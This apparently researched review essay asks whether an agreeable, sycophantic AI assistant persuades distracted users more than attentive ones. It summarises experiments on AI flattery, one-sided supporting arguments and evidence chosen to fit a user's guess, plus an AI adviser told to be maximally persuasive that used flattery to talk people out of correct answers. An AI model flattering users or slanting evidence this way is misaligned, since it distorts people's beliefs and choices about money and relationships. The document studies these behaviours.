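# Does distraction make an agreeable AI assistant more persuasive?

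## What the question asks

AI assistants tend to take the side of the person who is talking to them. If someone describes a plan, the assistant will often endorse it and offer arguments for it. Researchers usually call this sycophancy, and they have mostly measured its effects on people who read the replies on a screen and have nothing else to do. But many people talk to assistants while they drive, cook or work. Psychologists have studied since the 1960s how distraction changes people's responses to persuasive messages, and their work suggests that an agreeable reply might affect a distracted user differently. It is still unclear whether it affects such a user more, because no known experiment has varied both the assistant's agreement and the user's attention.

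Someone driving home, for example, might tell a voice assistant that they plan to lend their savings to a relative. The assistant replies that this sounds like a good idea and gives three reasons: the savings account pays little interest, a family loan spares the relative a bank's fees, and helping at a hard moment may bring the two closer. Each reason is plausible, but none addresses whether the relative can pay the money back or what the driver would do in an emergency without it.

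### Agreement and warmth

The reply shows agreement bias, an assistant's tendency to side with or praise a user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Most of the literature calls this "sycophancy", but *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) points out that a sycophant flatters others to gain an advantage, and a language model has no advantage to seek. Researchers also use the word for such different behaviours that *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fragmented construct.

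The difficult part of the definition is "do not warrant it", because an assistant that agrees with a sound plan is not biased. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test that counts a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has given some cue about what they believe or want, the reply moves toward that cue, and the move weakens the reply's factual grounding, its examination of premises, or its coverage of the alternatives. The savings reply meets all three, the last because it omits risks that anyone deciding about their savings would need to hear. If the assistant had first asked about repayment and judged the loan sensible from the answers, the same approval would not be sycophantic. A reply can meet all three conditions without saying anything false, which is useful here because all three of the assistant's reasons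 could be true. Applying the test takes judgement, and Li and colleagues had tried it on only 48 items when they published it.

A reply can also be biased in what it leaves unchallenged. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value people derive from their self-image. An assistant can preserve face by affirming the driver's generosity or by staying vague where a frank friend would object.

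Agreement is different from warmth. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) distinguish a model's stance (what it says) from its demeanour (how it says it), and they varied the two independently in an experiment on trust. An assistant could tell the driver in a flat, businesslike voice that lending the money is the right decision, or it could praise the driver's kindness at length and advise against the loan.

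People who read such conversations notice the difference between stance and demeanour. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 participants in three studies rated chatbots on a range of descriptions. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Uncritical agreement is close to stance, and the other two are close to demeanour. The groups were weakly to moderately correlated (0.27 to 0.62 in the second study), so readers who saw one tended to see the others but did not treat them as the same thing.

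The separation looks sharper inside the models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's internal activations over replies that showed a behaviour and subtracted the average over replies that did not. This gave them a direction for each behaviour, which they could add to the activations while the model was running. Adding the direction for wrongful agreement made the model agree more with false claims but left its praise almost unchanged, and adding the direction for praise did the reverse. They found the same pattern in three models of different sizes. Their main tests used arithmetic and simple facts, where agreement is plainly right or wrong, unlike with a family loan. But the separation also held in harder tests, including multi-turn conversations that followed no template and put only implicit pressure on the model to agree. The result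 makes it hard to treat "agreeable" as a single setting, and it means an experiment can in principle change a model's stance while keeping its warmth constant.

### Reasons and scrutiny

Besides approving, the assistant gave the driver added reasons, meaning arguments, examples and details that support what the user already said. Some definitions of sycophancy include this behavior. Under the definition in *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a sycophantic system may validate, amplify or align with a user's assertions, and added reasons are one way to amplify them. Added reasons also appear in experiments, sometimes without being studied separately. Sun and Wang instructed their agreeing assistant to match the user's view and "elaborate with supporting arguments", so its users received agreement and supporting arguments together.

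How such reasons affect a listener depends on how much the listener thinks about them. Persuasion researchers call this scrutiny of a message's merits "elaboration." The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is named after it. TheorizeIt's *Elaboration likelihood model* quotes their definition of elaboration as the extent to which a person examines the arguments in a message that bear on the issue. People who do a lot of this are using central processing and judge the message by its arguments, while those who do little are using peripheral processing and rely on simple cues, such as who is speaking and how pleasant they sound.

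Added reasons can persuade through their content or their number, so they can matter even to people who don't weigh them. An attentive driver might also think through the point about bank fees, decide that the relative would not have qualified for a bank loan anyway, and draw a worrying conclusion from that. A driver with less attention to spare might notice only that there were three reasons. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists the number of arguments as a peripheral cue, along with a speaker's likeability. Personal detail may add to the effect. Du and colleagues imagine a user who wants to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. They predict that replying "That's a great idea" would do less damage than the same reply followed by a compliment on the user's expertise in finance, but they did not test this.

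The two kinds of processing are ends of a scale, with most listening somewhere in between, and several factors move a person along it. In lecture slides on the model, Petty (2020) puts high distraction at the low-thinking end and high personal relevance at the high-thinking end. Both apply to the driver, who has a strong motive to think hard because the savings are their own, but is less able to do so while driving. A bored laboratory participant who is asked about a policy they do not care about may be equally distracted, but lacks that motive.

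Two further terms describe the distraction. Cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory, which holds what they are currently thinking about. Attention state is broader and covers how much attention a user is giving the assistant and what else they are doing. A driver waiting at a red light may have little load and plenty of attention for the assistant, but almost no attention for it half a minute later, while merging into traffic. Low load doesn't guarantee attention, since someone lying on a sofa may be under no load and still not be listening.

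The driver also wanted to make the loan before the conversation began, so the reply is a pro-attitudinal message, one that argues for a position the listener already favours. Listeners tend to counterargue, or think of objections, when they hear an unwelcome message, and distraction could help the speaker by interfering with this. A welcome message may provoke few objections. The thought disruption hypothesis holds that distraction suppresses whichever thoughts a message would mainly have evoked. If so, a distracted driver might even end up with fewer thoughts in favour of the plan. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to whether distraction makes the reply more or less persuasive.

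### What "more persuasive" can mean here

Persuasion usually means changing someone's mind, but this driver already agrees with the reply. The reply could still have made their view more extreme, from thinking the loan was a fairly good idea to thinking it was an excellent one. It could also have made them more confident in the same view, or more willing to act on it, for example by transferring the money that evening instead of sleeping on it.

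These need not change together. On a seven-point scale of support for the loan, the driver might answer six both before and after the conversation, but have stopped looking for reasons to wait. A researcher who asked only for that rating would record no effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, avoided this problem in their experiments on personal conflicts. They asked participants separately how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The first question comes close to measuring confidence, and the second readiness to act. For the driver, the second kind of question is probably more important, because a firmer opinion has no financial effect until the driver acts on it.

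An agreeable reply can also influence people by preventing a change in their views. The driver, left alone on the motorway, might have begun to have doubts and come home less keen. If the assistant's approval prevents that, it has influenced the decision even though every rating stays the same. Detecting this effect requires a comparison with similar people who received a different reply, because comparing each person's views before and after the conversation would show no change.

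None of these outcomes is a mistake in itself; the loan, for example, may turn out well. A measure of persuasion shows how far the reply influenced someone. Whether it should have is a separate judgement, of the kind the test by Li and colleagues is meant to provide.

### The interaction effect

The different reply should be neutral. In the example, a neutral assistant would give considerations for and against the loan without taking a side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments that make this kind of comparison. One AI affirmed users' views and reasoning, another stayed impartial and presented several perspectives, and both had identical instructions on tone and style. Some of the experiments added an AI that challenged users, as a separate condition. A challenge may have effects of its own, so if researchers compared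 agreement only with challenge, they could not tell whether agreement had encouraged people or challenge had discouraged them.

Subtracting the neutral result from the agreeable one gives the effect of agreement bias on a group of users. The question about distraction concerns the difference between two such effects, which statisticians call an interaction effect:

interaction effect = (agreeable − neutral, when distracted) − (agreeable − neutral, when attentive)

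A positive value means that agreement bias sways distracted users more than attentive ones. A negative value means that it sways them less.

An invented case shows why both subtractions are necessary. Suppose that researchers measure how far people move toward making the loan, in points on a rating scale, and find these averages:

| | After a neutral answer | After an agreeable answer | Effect of agreement |
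|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive users | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Distracted users | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the table, agreement added 0.2 to the shift for both distracted and attentive users, so the interaction effect is zero (0.2 − 0.2). Distracted users moved further than attentive users after both kinds of answer. Researchers who tested only agreeable assistants would therefore find a shift of 0.4 for distracted users and 0.3 for attentive users, and might well conclude, mistakenly, that distraction makes agreement bias more persuasive.

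Something like this could easily happen. A neutral answer contains warnings, and a driver who is busy with a junction may miss them, remember that the assistant discussed the plan calmly, and arrive home a little keener on it than before. Distraction would then have weakened the neutral answer's restraining effect. If the distracted users had moved 0.5 after an agreeable answer instead of 0.4, agreement would have added 0.3 in their row and the interaction effect would be 0.1. If they had moved only 0.3, the interaction effect would be −0.1, even though they would have moved as far as the attentive users who heard the same agreeable answer.

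The result also depends on measuring the effect of agreement as a difference in points. Agreement tripled the shift among attentive users (from 0.1 to 0.3) but only doubled it among distracted ones (from 0.2 to 0.4), so comparing ratios could suggest that distraction protects people. Differences in points are the better choice for the driver, because what matters is how much closer the reply brings them to handing over the money, and because a ratio becomes unstable when the neutral shift is close to zero. Researchers would need to choose the measure before they saw the data.

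### Questions that are easily confused with this one

Comparing the rows of the table as a whole shows whether distraction makes people easier to persuade of anything. In the invented case it does, but this has no bearing on agreement bias in particular. A distracted driver might be equally open to a radio advertisement, a passenger's opinion, or an assistant that argued against the loan. That would be a reason to worry about persuasion on the road in general, but not a reason to think that agreeable assistants gain more from distraction than other speakers do.

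Distracted users might also draw more agreement out of the assistant. A driver may say only that they are lending the money and ask what the assistant thinks, while a person at a desk may type out the terms of the loan and ask what could go wrong. Such differences in wording can change the reply. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same user statements with and without "What do you think?" at the end. Adding the question raised the share of replies with excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study measured praise rather than agreement, and its users were invented personas, none of them distracted, so it shows only that a few words can matter. If drivers do phrase things in ways that invite approval, they would hear more of it, and this could harm them even if each agreeable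 reply had the same effect on them as on anyone else. An experiment can separate the effect of each agreeable reply from the number of such replies by giving distracted and attentive participants the same replies.

Finally, distracted users may remember less. A driver who cannot name one of the three reasons an hour later may still have been influenced by them, since people can forget an argument but still believe its conclusion. An attentive user, meanwhile, may recall all three reasons because they stopped to look for flaws in them. A memory test is useful for checking whether the driver took in the reply at all, but it cannot replace asking what they now intend to do with the savings.

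## What agreeable AI answers do to attentive users

Researchers need to know how agreement bias affects attentive people before they can tell whether distraction changes that effect. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, participants had no second task, and some researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. These experiments give conflicting estimates. In some, agreeable replies made people more certain of their views, while in others they made no detectable difference to certainty. In one broad study of choices, advice from a measurably sycophantic model drew people away from their initial inclinations.

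### Conflicts with other people

The experiments on personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues found large effects. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all four disputes, the forum had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the forum, then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers steered them toward minor conflicts in which the blame was ambiguous, partly so that their views could change.

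The table gives the difference between people who received endorsement and people who received disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, stated source also varied (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
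| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already knew more about them than any reply could tell them. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing replies.

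Both ratings depended on whether the reply took the participant's side. Tone made no detectable difference, as a warm, human-sounding endorsement moved people about as far as a flat, machine-like one. It also didn't matter whether the researchers attributed the reply to a person or to an AI, although participants trusted the AI less.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. This limits the experiments' use here, since the difference between the two conditions combines the effects of endorsement and disapproval.

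Experiments with a neutral AI suggest that disapproval may account for much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either an agreeable or a neutral AI. After a single conversation, people who had talked to the agreeable AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral one. Blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the two are close enough that an effect on one might have been expected to appear in the other.

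The same work includes a three-week study in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with an AI every other day or, in a control group, used no AI. Users of the agreeable AI felt more certain of their perspectives than users of an AI that challenged them, though not significantly more certain than users of a neutral one. But they reported stronger intentions to act on the advice than users of either of the other AIs.

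### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Their three experiments included 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. For gun control, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants reported how much they supported it and how certain they were before the researchers randomly assigned them to different chatbots. The effects appeared even though people often hold political opinions for years, which might make them harder to change.

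The experiments also found that agreeable chatbots affected how extreme and certain people's views were by presenting one-sided facts, and that people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them. This fits the finding that tone did not matter in the conflict experiments, and it suggests that added reasons do affect people's views. If the result carries over to the savings loan, the three arguments for lending would do more to change an attentive person's mind than the remark that it sounds like a good idea. That person might not notice the slant, since participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

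The chatbots that shifted attitudes had explicit instructions to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes. The results therefore show what a strongly agreeable chatbot can do, but are weaker evidence about the assistants people ordinarily use.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested an ordinary model and three versions of it with different instructions: one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to be strongly sycophantic, agreeing even when that meant contradicting the facts. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a different answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

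Two hundred people then used one of the four versions to discuss three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. The version they used had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions, but it did affect how they felt about the conversation. The accuracy-first version was the most accurate but the least liked, which is the gap the paper's title refers to. Participants rated it as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary model. But the strongly sycophantic version was no more popular than the ordinary model, so people did not always prefer more agreement. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

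With about 50 people per version, the opinion study could easily have missed a modest effect. Counting how often people changed their opinions is also an insensitive way to detect entrenchment. The confidence measure was more informative, showing that people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than people who talked to the ordinary model. As in the three-week study, the difference appeared with the AI that was less willing to agree.

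Sun and Wang's experiment on stance and demeanour, in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars, also had mixed results. Attitudes toward the cars did not change significantly overall. In an exploratory analysis of people who started with a favourable or unfavourable view, that view stayed the same or grew stronger for 72.9% of those who had an agreeing assistant with a neutral manner and 67.9% of those whose agreeing assistant also paid compliments. For assistants that gave both sides, the figures were 57.1% with a neutral manner and 60.4% with compliments. These figures don't show that agreement entrenched people's views, because they include everyone whose view did not move. The average change was also slightly larger with the balanced assistants (0.45 points, against 0.34 and 0.40). At most, agreement seems to have kept some people from changing their views.

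The assistant's manner mattered more for trust. When it was neutral, participants rated it more authentic if it agreed with them than if it gave balanced answers (4.09 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale). When it paid compliments, they rated it less authentic if it agreed (3.55 against 4.03). Trust followed the same pattern, and some participants said the flattering, agreeing assistant seemed disingenuous. So attentive users can become suspicious of agreement, at least when it comes with a lot of praise.

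### Agreement as a biased sample of evidence

An agreeable assistant might mislead even a person who reasons well and doesn't want to be flattered. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain this by treating each reply as a piece of evidence and sycophancy as a bias in which evidence the assistant selects.

Their model starts with a user who has seen some data, *d₀*, and gives each possible explanation, or hypothesis *h*, a probability *p(h | d₀)*. The user states one hypothesis, *h\**, and receives a new piece of data, *d₁*. They then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

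p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A hypothesis gains credibility if it made the new data likely. This works well if the data reflect how the world is. A sycophantic assistant instead picks data that would be likely if *h\** were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as if the data were independent.

Suppose a player is trying to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 and thinks two rules equally likely: "each number is two more than the last" and "all the numbers are even". The second is correct. Every sequence that fits the first rule rises by two, but only, say, one in ten that fit the second do. The player guesses "rises by two", and the assistant offers 8-10-12 to fit that guess. If the player treats this as a random example of the true rule, it is ten times as likely under the guessed rule as under the other, so the player's confidence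 in the guess goes from 50% to about 91%. A second such example raises it to about 99%. But the assistant would have offered these sequences whichever rule was true, so the player has learned nothing from them.

Suppose many such players take part, and half guess each rule. After one example, those who guessed "rises by two" are 91% sure of it. Of those who guessed "all even", nine in ten see a sequence that rules out the other rule, and one in ten happens to see a sequence that rises by two and becomes 91% sure of the wrong rule. The average probability players give to "rises by two" is still exactly 50%. If the assistant had offered all the players random even numbers instead, the average would have fallen to about 9%. Batista and Griffiths prove in general that when users state hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think them, sycophantic data leave the group's average belief unchanged,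 while individual users become steadily surer of whatever they guessed.

The researchers tested this on 557 people with a version of the number game. Participants saw 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule, which was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the model chose its sequences.

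| Sequences the AI offered | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| The model's default choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default model, which had no instruction to agree, produced results statistically equivalent to those of a version designed to confirm people's guesses. Players who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as players who used the default model. The contrast between sequences that fit a player's guess and sequences that broke it was weaker, and the difference in how often players found the rule was not statistically significant. In a fifth condition, the researchers told the model to praise players enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about sequences. In that condition, 11.8%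 of players found the rule, which was not obviously worse than with the default model.

More people dropped out before the final confidence rating when the sequences were random (16.1%) than when they fitted the guess (1.8%), and those who left may have been the most confused. The dropouts are unlikely to explain the main result, because counting them as failures would lower the success rate for random sequences only from 29.5% to about 25%. A greater worry is that a five-minute number puzzle may not closely resemble advice about money or relationships. The model would apply to the savings loan if the user took the assistant's three reasons as a fair sample of the arguments for and against the plan. A user who suspected that the assistant had looked for supporting reasons would give them less weight.

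### Advice that moderated people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions instead of opinions, and their main result points the other way. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30 common in economics, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give to another person. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without advice, chat with an ordinary model, or chat with a version prompted to be more sycophantic.

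The ordinary model was already sycophantic. On average it gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. To measure the effect, the researchers compared people who leaned in opposite directions. For example, suppose that without advice, people inclined to be generous would give £6 and people inclined to be mean would give £2, a gap of £4. Advice that pushed both groups further in the direction they leaned would widen the gap, and advice that held them back would narrow it.

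The ordinary model narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely choices are spread). Choices moved closer together in 10 of the 30 tasks, with at least marginal statistical significance, and moved apart in one. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would drive choices apart.

The more sycophantic version was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the participant's leaning than one that did not, compared with 29 points for the ordinary model. Participants' choices converged less with this version than with the ordinary model, a difference far too large to put down to chance, but they ended up no further apart than the choices of people who had no advice. Agreement therefore pushed people toward their leanings, but something else in the advice had at least as strong an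 effect in the opposite direction.

The most likely explanation is the information the model provided. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting with the ordinary model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also converged more when the model gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. Convergence was unrelated to how long people spent chatting, which counts against the idea that the conversation merely gave them time to reflect. There was also no sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept. These findings are mostly correlations between what a conversation contained and what people then chose, so they are less certain than the main result, which rests on random assignment.

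Conlon and Schwardmann argue that people can allow for an assistant's bias if they expect it to favour their side. A user who knows that the assistant usually finds three reasons for any plan will learn little from hearing three reasons for this one, but may take notice if it finds only one. Agreement would then distort decisions only when there was more of it than people expected. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly showed more convergence than people who used it less. In their biased-sampling model, Batista and Griffiths assume instead that users take the evidence at face value. Players of the number game seemed to do so, possibly because they had no reason to think that an assistant running a puzzle would tailor its examples to their guesses.

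### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compared agreeable AI with. An agreeable AI leaves people clearly surer of themselves than one that disapproves of them or challenges them. Compared with a neutral AI, its effect on certainty is small or undetectable. An ordinary sycophantic model can even have a moderating effect compared with no AI at all, because that comparison also captures the effect of any useful advice the model gives.

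The number game shows why the first two of these comparisons can look so different. After three rounds, the change in confidence differed by about 62 points between players who used the default model and players who saw random sequences. Only 5 of those points came from the default model raising confidence. The other 57 came from random sequences lowering it, which was appropriate because most players were wrong. Agreement therefore did harm in this game mainly by preventing doubts that players would otherwise have had.

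More of the difference comes from how much useful information the sycophantic replies contained. The ordinary model in the economic tasks slanted its arguments, but it still mentioned considerations on the other side and often had information that the participant lacked. The sequences in the number game were all valid examples of the rule, but they gave players almost no useful information because they fit the players' guesses equally well. In the conflict experiments, the assistant had only the user's account of the dispute, and the agreeable version was significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An agreeable reply to the savings question may or may not be informative. If it approved of the loan but also asked whether the relative had a steady income, an attentive person might become more cautious.

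Topic probably matters too, but the evidence for this is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between objective tasks, which have a correct answer, and subjective ones, or between moral and non-moral tasks. Their tasks did not include a quarrel with a friend, so the results do not rule out that people are easier to sway about an ambiguous personal conflict than about gun control. No experiment has yet tested the same agreeable and neutral assistants on conflicts, politics and economic choices with the same measures.

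Studies that compare an agreeable AI with a neutral or less agreeable one provide the most relevant figures for comparison with distracted users. They suggest that an agreeable reply has a modest effect on attentive people, which shows more readily in their choices and intention to act than in their stated certainty. Because the effect is modest, distraction could increase it substantially, but a reduction would be hard to detect, since an experiment would need a great many participants to tell a small effect from a slightly smaller one.

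### Flattery and the enjoyment of thinking

If the useful content of a reply partly protects attentive people, they presumably have to think about the reply to benefit from it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. In the conversations that mattered most, its assistants argued against the participant's answer, so they were not agreeable in the sense used so far. But the experiments are about how an assistant wins people over, and flattery turned out to be one of the ways.

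Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In one experiment, some participants' adviser argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the correct answer the participant had been most confident about. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

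Among participants who got no feedback on whether the adviser had been right, the always-wrong adviser talked 48% out of their correct answer. An adviser that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 21% and the previously reliable one 67%. People evidently could learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only when someone told them it had been wrong. In ordinary life, people often don't get that feedback when they need it. Someone who lends money to a relative, for example, is unlikely to find out the same evening whether the advice was sound.

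The 48% comes from a group of about 50 psychology students who had no financial incentive to be right, and the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The conversation itself seems to account for much of the effect. When a message gave the wrong answer with no argument, and again no feedback, only 16% gave in to a source that had always been wrong.

Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, which produced 3,563 conversations, flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. When the AI flattered a participant in its opening message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into one of about 71%. In the three experiments that measured personality, the people who best resisted persuasion scored high on need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. The success rate was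 3.9 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition. Self-rated expertise in the subject gave no such protection.

Together, these two patterns look like what the elaboration likelihood model would predict. Flattery would act as a peripheral cue, and people who enjoy thinking would rely on it less. One might then conclude that anything that reduces thinking, such as driving, makes flattery more powerful.

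But the data do not show that flattery made the AI more persuasive, because nobody assigned the flattery at random. An AI might flatter people who already sound persuadable. Jones and colleagues reduced this problem by looking at opening messages and allowing for what the participant had first said, but they note that only random assignment could establish a causal effect. Cheng and colleagues did assign tone at random and found that a warm manner made no difference to people's judgements, although warmth is not quite the same as flattery and their participants were hearing about a dispute, not a physics problem. Flattery is not essential to persuasion. In the last of the four experiments, the researchers switched to a newer model, which flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations instead of 40%. In opening conversations where it disagreed with participants, it still persuaded 83%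 of them, though it was usually arguing for the correct answer.

Need for cognition is a lasting trait, and people who score high on it may also differ from others in education, reasoning ability or how seriously they took the experiment. Any of these could have helped them resist. Even if thinking protected them, the correlation compares different people in similar conditions, so it cannot show how one person's susceptibility would change between working at a desk and driving on a motorway. The association was also modest. After correction for the number of traits tested, it remained significant for changes in confidence but fell just short of significance for changes of answer.

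For a closer test, researchers would check whether flattery worked best on the people who least enjoy thinking, those with a low need for cognition. If it worked equally well on everyone, flattery and low need for cognition might independently make people easier to persuade. To learn whether scrutiny itself matters, researchers would have to vary how closely people can scrutinize what they hear, by giving some of them another task while they listen.

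## How distraction changes persuasion

Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby reported an early experiment on distraction in *On Resistance to Persuasive Communications* (1964). They played students a speech attacking college fraternities. Some students watched a film of the speaker, and others heard the same speech over an unrelated comic film. Fraternity members moved further toward the speaker's view if they watched the comic film. The choice of film made no clear difference among students outside the fraternities.

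Festinger and Maccoby thought that fraternity members hearing such a speech would normally argue against it in their heads, and that the comic film took up the attention they needed to do so. The other students had less to defend, so they had fewer objections for the film to block. If distraction only blocked objections, it would hardly affect how persuasive an assistant is when it approves of a driver's plan, because the driver has little wish to object.

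### Disrupted thoughts or justified effort

The thought disruption hypothesis extends Festinger and Maccoby's idea to favourable thoughts. It predicts that distraction makes a poor message more persuasive by interrupting objections, and a good message less persuasive by interrupting approval.

A rival account, effort justification, came from Festinger's own theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. Following an unwelcome speech while distracted takes a lot of effort. People who have made that effort may feel uncomfortable if they think the speech was worthless, and they can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the speaker had a point. On this account, more distraction leads to more effort and therefore more agreement, whether the arguments are good or bad.

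Petty, Wells and Brock tested the two accounts against each other in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Students listened to a recorded message while noting where Xs flashed on a screen. More frequent flashes made the task more demanding. Flashing Xs, unlike a comic film, probably don't put anyone in a good mood, so a change in agreement is easier to attribute to the loss of attention.

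In the first experiment, the message argued for higher tuition fees at the students' own university. It had a weak version, with arguments that were easy to rebut, and a strong version, with arguments that were hard to rebut. The researchers used four levels of distraction, from none to high. As distraction increased, students agreed more with the weak version and less with the strong one. Effort justification cannot explain the drop in agreement with the strong version, because the students who worked hardest to follow it should have agreed with it most.

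*The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976), a University of British Columbia thesis, found that distraction did not increase persuasion, which is a different problem for effort justification. The thesis concluded that the dissonance account could not explain this result and that disrupted counterarguing fitted better. Its topic was a cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that people have rarely had to defend it. People may have few objections ready when such a belief is attacked, so distraction would have little to suppress.

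### A message that students wanted to hear

The second experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock is closer to the driver's situation because its messages were pro-attitudinal, arguing for a cut in tuition fees that students could be expected to favour. The researchers again used a weak and a strong version, but this time they compared only low and medium distraction. The table gives average agreement on their index, where higher numbers mean more agreement.

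| | Low distraction | Medium distraction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak message | −1.45 | 0.01 | +1.46 |
| Strong message | 0.95 | 0.42 | −0.53 |
| Advantage of the strong message | 2.40 | 0.41 | −1.99 |

Under low distraction, the weak message did badly even though it argued for something students wanted. Under medium distraction, it did much better, and the strong message lost most of its advantage. Agreement with the strong message did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so the experiment is better evidence that distraction makes weak arguments more persuasive than that it makes strong arguments less persuasive.

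This result is also hard to explain with effort justification. Listening to someone argue for lower fees shouldn't create much dissonance in a student who wants them, yet agreement with the weak message still rose. Thought disruption can explain the rise if students objected to the weak arguments even though they liked the conclusion.

However, the groups were small, and the experiment had no undistracted group, so it does not show how attentive students would have responded. It also did not test heavy distraction. Macmillan's textbook figure *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion* describes the more distracted students as "highly distracted", but their distraction was only medium. A driver joining a motorway may have less attention to spare than they did and may miss the assistant's reasons altogether.

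A similar pattern could appear if distracted students simply did not take in the arguments. The strength of the arguments could not then affect them, so their opinions of the weak and strong messages would converge. Under the thought-disruption explanation, people hear an argument but cannot think about it much. The difference matters for protecting drivers, because an assistant could repeat a warning that a driver had missed, but repetition might not help a driver who heard it and had no attention left to think about it.

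### What this predicts for an agreeable assistant

Petty and Cacioppo built these findings into the elaboration likelihood model. Unlike thought disruption alone, the model predicts that peripheral cues matter more as people scrutinize a message less.

Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments that varied motivation. Simply Psychology describes one from 1981, in which Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had 145 students listen to a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. Students who expected the exams to start the following year responded to the quality of the arguments, while those who expected them in ten years responded mainly to whether the speaker was a Princeton professor or a high-school student.

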